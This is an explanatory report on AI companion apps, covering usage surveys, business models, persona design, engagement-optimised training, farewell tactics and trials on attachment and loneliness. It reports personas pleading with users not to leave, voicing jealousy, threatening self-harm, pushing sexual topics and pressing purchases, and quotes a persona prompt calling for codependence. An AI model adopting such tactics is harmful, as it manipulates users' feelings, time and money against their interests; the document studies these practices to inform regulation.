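# Regulating persona design and emotional marketing of AI companions

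## AI companions, their business model and what the law can regulate

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or marketed to sustain a personal relationship with its user across many conversations. Better-known examples include Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai. Users pick or build a character and return to it over weeks or months, as they would to a friend, romantic partner or confidant. The provider is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. The persona is the character, with its name, looks, voice, backstory, professed feelings and way of speaking.

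The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues audited five of the most popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) by signing up as new users, exploring every feature and then paying for a subscription.

Engineered intimacy is closeness that a provider creates through design choices, such as having the persona profess affection, remember earlier conversations or send unprompted messages. Emotional marketing means selling a product by promising or invoking feelings such as love, care or relief from loneliness. The app-store descriptions that Rauh and colleagues collected contain many examples. Paradot offers "support, companionship, solace", and HiWaifu offers a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend".

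People also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for company, which makes it hard to define AI companions in law. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying systems and overlap in use, so it distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the features that serve it. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 467 American and British adults who already talked to AI for social reasons. Asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot, 19.7% a dedicated companion app, and the rest AI inside a social media platform. They spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with it. A law that covers only products with a relational purpose would therefore not cover the companions that most of these respondents named. Extending the law to any chatbot to which someone has grown attached would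 bring in ChatGPT with all its other uses.

### How many people use them

Published figures run from 4% to 72%, and much of the spread seems to come from the wording of the question.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, about half of whom used chatbots. In the same survey, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Emotional support is a more common use among younger adults, with one in five of those under 30 saying they get it from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

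British figures look higher. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once. Of these users, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and 44%, or roughly 9% of the whole sample, used one at least weekly. Even that 9% is probably too high for the country, because they recruited through an online panel in which 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite.

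Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) announced a survey by the American nonprofit, which studies children and media. It found that 72% of American teenagers had used a companion at least once and about half were regular users. The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters that one can text or talk with at any time, and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted that this definition included tools such as ChatGPT. Robb, a co-author of the survey report, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with such tools, though he thought the true number was still large. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) describes a Pew survey of US teenagers that asked about narrower uses and found much lower shares, with 16% using AI for casual conversation and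 12% for emotional support or advice.

A French survey from 2026 avoids some of this trouble because it asked about companions separately from general-purpose chatbots, voice assistants and AI inside social media. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 970 young people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents between 24 and 30 June for interface, a European think tank. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, although most of these services bar children under 13 in their terms. Among teenagers who used companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 57% of those who used AI inside social media and 45% of those who used general-purpose AI.

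These are the children's own impressions, and Galissaire warns against reading them as evidence of addiction. EconoTimes' *French Parents Underestimate 11- and 12-Year-Olds’ Weekly Use of General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that interface described its sample of parents as representative, but its sample of young people only as large enough to analyse by age group. Parents seem to be a poor source on children's AI use, since 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds in the survey reported using general-purpose AI weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%.

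Confiding in a chatbot of some kind is far more common than using a companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reported that nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Leaving aside the 72% figure, which is too broad, it seems that only a minority regularly use dedicated companions, perhaps one in ten young people or slightly more, while a much larger group discuss personal matters with products not sold for that purpose.

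### How providers earn money

Companion providers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six widely used apps and found advertising in three of them (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) and paid extras in all but one, the wellness app Flourish. They argue that each of these income sources grows with user engagement, though in different ways.

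A provider earns more from a subscription the longer the user keeps it. If one subscriber in ten cancels each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and, at $20 a month, pays $200. If the provider cuts cancellations to 8%, the average rises to twelve and a half months and $250, with no change in price and no new customers. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users over the long run, so small gains in retention matter to them. An extra hour of conversation within a month brings a flat-fee provider no direct revenue and adds to its computing costs, but it makes the user less likely to cancel. Computing costs are also becoming less of a reason to limit use. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a study of how chatbot platforms combine advertising with subscriptions, notes that the price of running models of comparable quality has fallen sharply.

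In-app purchases give companies a more direct incentive to increase the time users spend in the app, since users can buy something in every session. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues used an in-app currency, which makes real prices harder to see and tends to leave users with a small unspent balance that gives them a reason to return. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users some of this currency for their first visit each day. Linky put the daily reward on its subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the subscription offers every day.

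The link is clearest with advertising. HiWaifu showed users an unskippable full-screen video ad every time they opened a chat. Conversations also reveal what people want or worry about, which makes the advertising more valuable. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites Meta's use of people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads.

Advertising has since spread to general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to introduce it on ChatGPT. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper (Goutbeek, 2026), argues that this gives providers reasons to foster emotional dependence (dependent users find it harder to switch), to make chatbots more agreeable and humanlike, and to draw out intimate information. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's share of US digital advertising spending rose from under 0.2% to nearly 0.5% in the third quarter of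 2026 (吳, 2026, *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*). In the same quarter, ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the world's highest-earning app.

None of this proves that a given provider set out to make its users dependent. A revenue model shows only what would be profitable, and pressuring users can also backfire. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative messages made people more inclined to quit the app. Still, these commercial incentives mean that a regulator cannot rely on providers' self-interest to keep attachment within healthy limits.

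### Claims, behaviour and notices

A rule for companions can address what the provider says about the product, how the product behaves, or what the user is told.

A provider's statements include its advertisements, app-store descriptions and the text on its subscription page. Replika's provider promises improved mental well-being in the app's store description, and Rauh and colleagues found apps whose providers claimed that the characters had "infinite" memory. A regulator can check such a claim against the facts or ask the provider to prove it. The provider can comply by changing the words without changing the product.

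Rules on behaviour govern the product itself, including whether the persona professes love, what it remembers, when it sends messages and how it responds to a goodbye. One example is Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026. According to Galissaire, it would require providers to avoid designs that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Applying such a rule requires evidence of how a design is likely to affect people, which is not needed to show that a statement about memory is false.

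The law can regulate what users are told by requiring providers to give them certain information, such as a notice that the persona is software or a clear statement of the renewal price. A provider can add a notice without changing its advertising or design. Whether the notice helps depends on what users do after reading it.

Marketing claims are harder to separate from product behaviour in AI companions than in most goods, because some of what a companion says also promotes sales. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika showed the persona's animated figure in the background of the subscription screen, and that the figure expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, then offered an upgrade when the user clicked to see them. When the researchers wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied,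 "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply."

That last sentence can be read as a false claim or as part of a performance. It tells a paying customer something untrue at the moment of cancelling, since there is no good reason to think the software will miss anyone. But the customer pays for the product to play an affectionate character, and a provider could fairly say that few adults take such a character's lines as statements of fact. It can also be unclear whether the provider or the AI model produced the humanlike content. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances in which an app presented its character as humanlike. They traced 67 to the interface, which the provider designs, and 84 to text or images that the model generated, but could not tell how much each contributed in the other 20. They also sometimes disagreed about what counts as manipulation, including in the case of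 a character's message of thanks after a purchase.

The case for treating a persona's words as the provider's own sales talk seems strongest when the user is paying or cancelling, because the persona's expressions of affection then bear on a decision about money, whether a person or a model wrote them. The case is weaker in ordinary conversation, where a rule on behaviour fits better.

### The example app

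Bodies of law that use different words for similar things are easier to compare when applied to a single invented product. The example here is a companion app that costs $20 a month and is advertised as "a partner who truly cares". When the user says goodbye, the persona pleads with them to stay. It also offers a locked photo of itself that the user can open for a fee.

De Freitas and colleagues quote Replika's slogan as "The AI companion who cares". They also describe farewell tactics, which are emotional messages that tend to keep a departing user in the conversation, and give "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" as an example. In another of their examples, the persona mentions a selfie it took that day and asks whether the user wants to see it, and the app charges for the picture.

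The slogan is a claim by the provider. The plea is behaviour, though it also implies a feeling that the software gives no sign of having. With the photo, the persona makes a sale during a conversation. An on-screen notice that the partner is an AI would not remove any of the three.

The existing rules that might apply to AI companions require very different amounts of evidence of harm, even within one statute. To prove deception, the US Federal Trade Commission must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The Commission may therefore find it easier to challenge an advertising slogan than a companion's emotional plea, even if the plea does more to keep the user paying.

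## How a persona builds attachment and keeps users talking

A language model writes a companion's lines, but the provider decides how to train and instruct the model, what the app stores about the user, and what the app measures, sends and sells. The table lists the main parts.

| Part | What the provider sets | What the user sees | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character instructions | The persona's temperament and its relationship to the user | A consistent character, such as a jealous girlfriend | Playing along with the role |
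| Training for engagement | Which replies count as good ones | Replies that invite an answer | Continuing the conversation |
| Memory | What the app stores, and for how long | References to earlier conversations | Disclosing personal details |
| Professed feelings and needs | Whether the persona may claim love, loneliness or fear | Declarations and requests for reassurance | Comforting the persona |
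| Romantic escalation | How soon and how far the persona may go | Flirting, proposals, sexual content | Accepting more intimacy |
| Unprompted messages | When notifications go out, and their content | A message from the persona while the app is closed | Returning |
| Affection scores | What earns points, and what points unlock | Hearts, levels, streaks | Daily visits and long conversations |
| Paid intimacy | What is free and what costs money | Message limits, locked photos | Paying in an emotional moment |

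### Character instructions

Before each conversation, the provider gives the model hidden instructions describing the character it should play. The clearest public example is the instructions for Ani, an animated character that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted xAI instructions in which Ani is "codependent" and should "be explicit and initiate". 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several characters, including Ani.

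*xAI Ani System Prompt*, a repost of what appears to be the full prompt, gives Ani a small-town childhood and a dog named Dominus. In it, Ani is "CRAZY IN LOVE" with the user, expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and shouts expletives when jealous. It also includes an instruction to avoid asking users whether they are comfortable with a topic, on the grounds that this feels unnatural.

Conger (2025), in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, interviewed a user who told the chatbot Ani that he was married and did not want future conversations to be intimate. "She just went berserk on me," he recalled. Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy, which is what the reposted instructions call for.

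Other providers leave much of this writing to users. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25 when interviewed. Thirteen then completed a diary exercise in which they chose screenshots from their chat histories in response to prompts about key moments. One woman had dated a character on Character.AI. The company provided the model and the platform, but a user had created the character's personality, modelling it on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman did not know. The character seemed a gentleman at first, but later it told her that she looked like an idiot, objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party and threatened to kill itself when she wanted to break up.

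### Training on what keeps users talking

Training changes the model itself, so it affects every character that runs on it. Chai Research, which makes the Chai app, described an early method in unusual detail in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023). The company used a version of GPT-J, a small open language model, tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had led to bland replies. It then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether a given reply would keep the user talking.

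The second model learned from 50 million partial conversations in Chai's own logs. A reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of further messages. A threshold of two messages worked best. In live use, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

Irvine and colleagues found that users of this system had conversations up to 70% longer than users of the same chatbot without the scoring. In a separate 30-day test, they compared different definitions of a good reply. Scoring replies by whether the conversation continued made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. Scoring them by whether the user accepted the reply instead of requesting a new one made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining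 the two raised retention by 30.3%. The replies that most lengthen a session therefore differ somewhat from those that bring users back, and retention matters more for subscription income.

The continuation labels affect goodbyes, which Irvine and colleagues do not discuss. If a user says goodnight and the chatbot answers "Sleep well", the user will usually send nothing more, so the reply is labeled a failure in the training data, whereas a question that gets two more messages from the user is labeled a success. A model trained on such data could learn to delay departing users even if no one at the company had thought about farewells.

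Chai's next paper on the subject, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), measured engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. Much larger companies have since adopted similar goals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters over a week) and its depth (how much those people used them).

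Meta's main training signal came from annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also tried signals from real users and kept two for selecting training examples: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta also trained the model to send pictures unasked when an image might enrich the conversation.

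Meta's method seems less likely than Chai's to teach a model to plead with users to stay, because it trains on annotators' choices rather than directly on lonely users' decisions to keep talking. But Meta still judged each version by engagement. The response metrics that Nie and colleagues list, which include length, emojis, positive sentiment and preachy tone, don't cover how a character handles a goodbye.

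Training also affects how much the character instructions matter. During the project, the model's rate of following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. As models follow instructions more reliably, whoever writes those instructions gains more control over what the user encounters.

### Memory, neediness and romance

Memory makes a persona seem attentive. A woman who had used Replika told Chen and Hiniker that she grew fonder of her companion as the app kept records and adapted to her. When another participant's companion mentioned a small detail from days before, she took it as genuine care. Users who disclose more get better conversation. They also have more to lose by leaving, because a rival app starts with no shared history.

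Many of the companions professed needs of their own, and some users responded by looking after them. When one participant mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, replied that it worried he might stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was wrong. Another participant's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she "kept swearing" that she did.

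Some personas move towards romance faster than others. Users told Conger that Ani tends to turn to sexual topics sooner than Valentine, xAI's male companion in the same app. Romance can also begin with a chatbot that isn't sold for that purpose. A participant who used Claude and Gemini said that her romance started when the chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had written, it replied, "Well, would you be willing?" She was happy to accept, but others did not welcome the escalation. One woman argued with her companion because it steered every topic to sex, and it answered that sexuality was part of its nature.

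### Notifications, scores and prices

Companion apps also contact users outside the conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of Grok, run between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts that represented teenagers. The companions sent push notifications inviting users to continue, including in sexual scenarios. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study received similar messages from a Character.AI companion while visiting her human boyfriend. One read, "Oh, why are you with a person and not me right now?"

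Grok's companions also score users' interactions, which can make confiding in the persona a way to progress in a game. Euronews (2025) reported that, by the chatbot's own description, Ani has an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether she blushes or sends a heart. According to online guides that Conger consulted, users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. Common Sense Media found that spending time with a companion raised the relationship level, and that keeping up a streak of visits unlocked clothing for the companion.

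Providers can charge for access to a companion or for more messages. xAI reserves full access to its companions for paying subscribers. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used an app named BIMOBIMO, which gave her a set number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back. "And then you have to pay for more," she said. Nothing in her account shows that the provider planned the quarrels, but a message limit and a quarrelsome character are enough to produce the same result.

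Providers can also withdraw intimacy. Conger recounts that in 2023 Replika blocked new users from erotic conversations after Italian regulators asked whether minors could access such conversations. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed the feature.

Chen and Hiniker call the behaviour they found "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests and against their own. "Deceptive pattern" is another name for a dark pattern, and "deceptive" does not have its legal meaning here. A companion that begs for reassurance may fit the definition without making a claim that a court would call false. The category is older than generative AI and includes on-screen characters that press children to keep playing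 and buttons that shame people for declining an offer.

The definition depends on whose interests a pattern serves, which is often hard to determine. A companion that remembers a birthday pleases the user and helps the provider keep a customer. Chen and Hiniker also studied a small sample, which included people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share. Their study is good evidence that these patterns occur on many platforms, but it cannot show how often.

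### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched transcripts for 60 farewell expressions and found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from one of their earlier experiments. The share rose with conversation length and passed half among some of the longest conversations, so an app gets this warning that a user is about to leave most often from its most engaged users.

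They then audited six apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. The abstract describes these as 1,200 "real farewells", but the users were simulated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote four messages to the companion, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders sorted the companion's replies into six tactics:

- **Premature exit:** suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.
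- **Fear of missing out:** hinting at something the user will get by staying.
- **Emotional neglect:** implying that the persona will suffer if the user goes.
- **Pressure to respond:** demanding an answer.
- **Ignoring the goodbye:** carrying on as if the user had not sent it.
- **Restraint:** describing the user as physically unable to leave, or as needing permission.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The widely quoted 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Since these replies came after only four exchanges with a new user, the tactics do not depend on a long relationship. The audit does not show whether they become more or less common after months of use.

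De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with US adults to measure the effect on users. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, but the final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five tactics. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the same tactics or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results with those of the audit.

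| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent (average) | Further seconds spent (average) | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
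| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the fear-of-missing-out message, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent an average of 3.60 further messages, compared with 0.23 for people who received a neutral goodbye. The multiple is so large partly because that baseline is close to zero. The most effective tactic kept people chatting for only about a minute and a half.

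Curiosity explained much of that effect. Anger was the more consistent factor in the other conditions. It led people to send more messages and write more words, but not to spend more time, which fits a short, angry reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. Because some of the extra messages were repeated goodbyes, the number of messages is a poor measure of interest in the product. The repeated goodbyes also support the view that the tactics interfered with a choice people had already made.

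The second experiment used a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people and tested only the fear-of-missing-out message. The message worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Participants who received it did not enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than those who got a neutral reply.

Users' resentment gives providers a reason to avoid some tactics but not others. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all made people more inclined to quit. Appeals to fear of missing out did not, even though participants rated them as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A provider that looked only at its own retention figures might drop the first three tactics and keep the fourth.

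All these results come from brief conversations between strangers and a test chatbot, or from reading a single exchange. De Freitas and colleagues measured time, messages and opinions about the app, but not whether anyone lost sleep, spent too much money or became dependent. They name psychological harm as a question for later research.

### Design, imitation or side effect

A rule that requires intent applies to a pleading persona only if someone at the provider wanted it to plead, or at least wanted the result. None of the studies above establishes whether this is true of farewell tactics. De Freitas and colleagues list as open questions what causes the tactics and whether designers know how common they are. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but they infer this from what the chatbots wrote and what users experienced, without evidence from inside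 the companies.

A company's intent is easiest to show for features outside the conversation, because somebody has to decide that a streak unlocks clothing or that a photo costs money. Written instructions for the persona are almost as good as evidence. If the reposted instructions for Ani are genuine, xAI chose to make her jealous. 404 Media also quoted the instructions for another Grok persona, a conspiracy theorist, which include the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

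Models can also pick up this behaviour from human writing, which is full of lovers who beg, sulk and threaten. Chai preferred a model tuned on novels, which shows how useful such material is for making a chatbot livelier. Some of these phrases are also ordinary politeness, as when a host says "You're leaving already?" to a guest. Five of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants named only general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek), and some of the five described the same flirting and neediness as users of dedicated apps did. This suggests that a chatbot can act needy even if its provider didn't write a needy character. The evidence is weak, though, because users can ask for a romance themselves, and at least one of the five had set up the scene in which his companion climbed into his bed.

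The remaining possibility is that training for engagement produces farewell tactics as a side effect. Chai's continuation labels show how this could happen, but the audit offers little support for it. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used any tactics, even though its provider had published this training method. The comparison does not rule the explanation out, because the company may have changed its training since 2023 and the apps offered different characters. Flourish used no farewell tactics, which shows that a companion can let people leave. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that a provider's aims matter, which seems plausible but rests on one app.

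Providers could find out more easily than outsiders what causes a companion's pleas when a user says goodbye. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta checks whether a stylistic habit, such as a stock phrase or heavy emoji use, appears more often in the replies that training favours, and whether it becomes more common after each stage of training. Providers could check for these pleas in the same way. They could also run one model with and without a character's instructions and compare the farewells. De Freitas and colleagues have published rates for named apps, so those providers would find it hard to argue that they do not know about the pleas. This matters under any rule that depends on what a company knew as well as what it intended.

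In the example app, the provider must have chosen to lock the photo and charge for it. The plea at the end of a conversation could come from an instruction, from the model's initial training text or from its later training, and the user would see the same words in each case. A regulator could measure how often the app produces such pleas just by opening an account and ending a few hundred conversations, but to prove intent it would probably need the character instructions, the training labels and the results of internal tests, which companies seldom publish.

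## Evidence that AI companions harm or help their users

Critics of AI companions worry that users may lose money or time, become emotionally dependent, withdraw from other people, suffer when a provider changes the product, or harm themselves. Researchers have studied these harms very unevenly. They have run randomised trials on attachment and loneliness, but most of the public evidence on self-harm comes from lawsuits over individual deaths.

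The least studied type of harm is probably financial, although providers could measure users' spending on companions from their own sales records. None of the trials below recorded this spending. They also provide little evidence about lost time, because researchers in the longer trials told participants how often to chat. De Freitas and colleagues measured how many extra minutes users stayed in their farewell experiments, but only within a single session.

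### How researchers measure dependence

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial of ChatGPT that measured dependence with two questionnaires, the ADS-9 and the PCUS (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The ADS-9 covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the other party. Its developers validated it by checking that its scores tracked dependence on other people. The PCUS covers excessive and compulsive use of ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues, who published it in 2024, described their validation as preliminary.

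A score on the ADS-9 may mean something different when the other party is software. Someone who says they would miss a chatbot could be describing a pleasant habit they would drop within a week. The trial also reported average scores, which do not show how many people had a serious problem.

The other large trial, by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured attachment instead. The researchers asked people how sad they felt when conversations ended, whether they felt understood, whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and how comfortable they were confiding in it. They also recorded whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end, a measure that did not rely on a questionnaire.

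Neither trial tested whether people found it hard to cut down, which is central to emotional dependence. To test this, researchers would have to ask users to stop and then count how many did. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT users. Of the participants who were assigned to give up AI assistants for two weeks and completed the study, 81% fully complied. But they earned $80 for doing so, had agreed to the terms in advance and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. A similar study of people in a relationship with an AI companion would be more informative about dependence than another questionnaire.

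### The OpenAI and MIT trial

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day.

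In a month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, participants' loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbot use caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The trial's most worrying result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. The link was stronger for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale) than for loneliness (0.03 on a four-point scale). However, the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Someone going through a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not rule out this explanation.

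Accounts of the trial differ on the effects of the assigned conditions. The March 2025 text reported that, at a given amount of use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Another abstract of the same trial, on the MIT Media Lab's website, reports no significant effects from the conditions. The second account seems safer to rely on because the first compares people with equal use, which undoes part of the random assignment. People in the expressive-voice group talked for longer than people in the text group (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4).

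The sample was also an odd one for judging companions, since 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot and average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on the five-point scale. Participants who had used companions before tended to end the month with higher scores, but they may have differed from the others in many ways.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a persona. The researchers made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, either more or less "relationship-seeking" by using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its writing towards some trait. At the most relationship-seeking setting, the chatbot showed humour and personality, simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences,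 disclosed more about itself over time and showed interest in its bond with the user. At the least relationship-seeking setting, it was formal and distant.

The team prepared five versions and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the rest discussed British policy. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the four-week trial. Most outcomes use a 100-point scale, but the two health outcomes use standard deviations, which express an effect relative to the normal spread between people.

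| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
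| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster among users of the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that psychologists know from addiction.

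Among individual participants, 23% became sadder about conversations ending even as they enjoyed the AI less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would show this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11.

Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a sign of "dependency formation", which goes somewhat further than the data. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and some regret at the end of a month-long routine is normal. The trial did not show that people in this group slept badly, neglected friends or tried to stop and failed. The attachment result is more solid because it came from a large randomized sample and appeared on several measures.

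The study also found no change in health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so four weeks of extra warmth probably did the average adult little good or harm. Everyone in the comparison was talking to an AI, so the result does not show how a warm companion compares with having none. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy, but about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent better, without doing direct harm.

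### Whether relief from loneliness lasts

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of benefit. Its first study found that users' reviews of companion apps often described relief from loneliness, and experiments then tested the effect. According to a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

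The 2024 preprint of the same paper describes a week-long experiment in which participants talked to a companion every day. They were less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were also significantly less lonely after the session than a control group. Loneliness in the companion group fell by about 0.9 points a day over the week, which is modest given that the control group averaged about 37 points on the second day. Participants underestimated how much the companion would help them, so high expectations alone probably don't explain the result.

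These measurements came right after a conversation, when any benefit should be largest. A two-week Canadian trial found no cumulative reduction in loneliness from chatting with an AI. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers there randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student every day, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, while the chatbot did no better than the journal.

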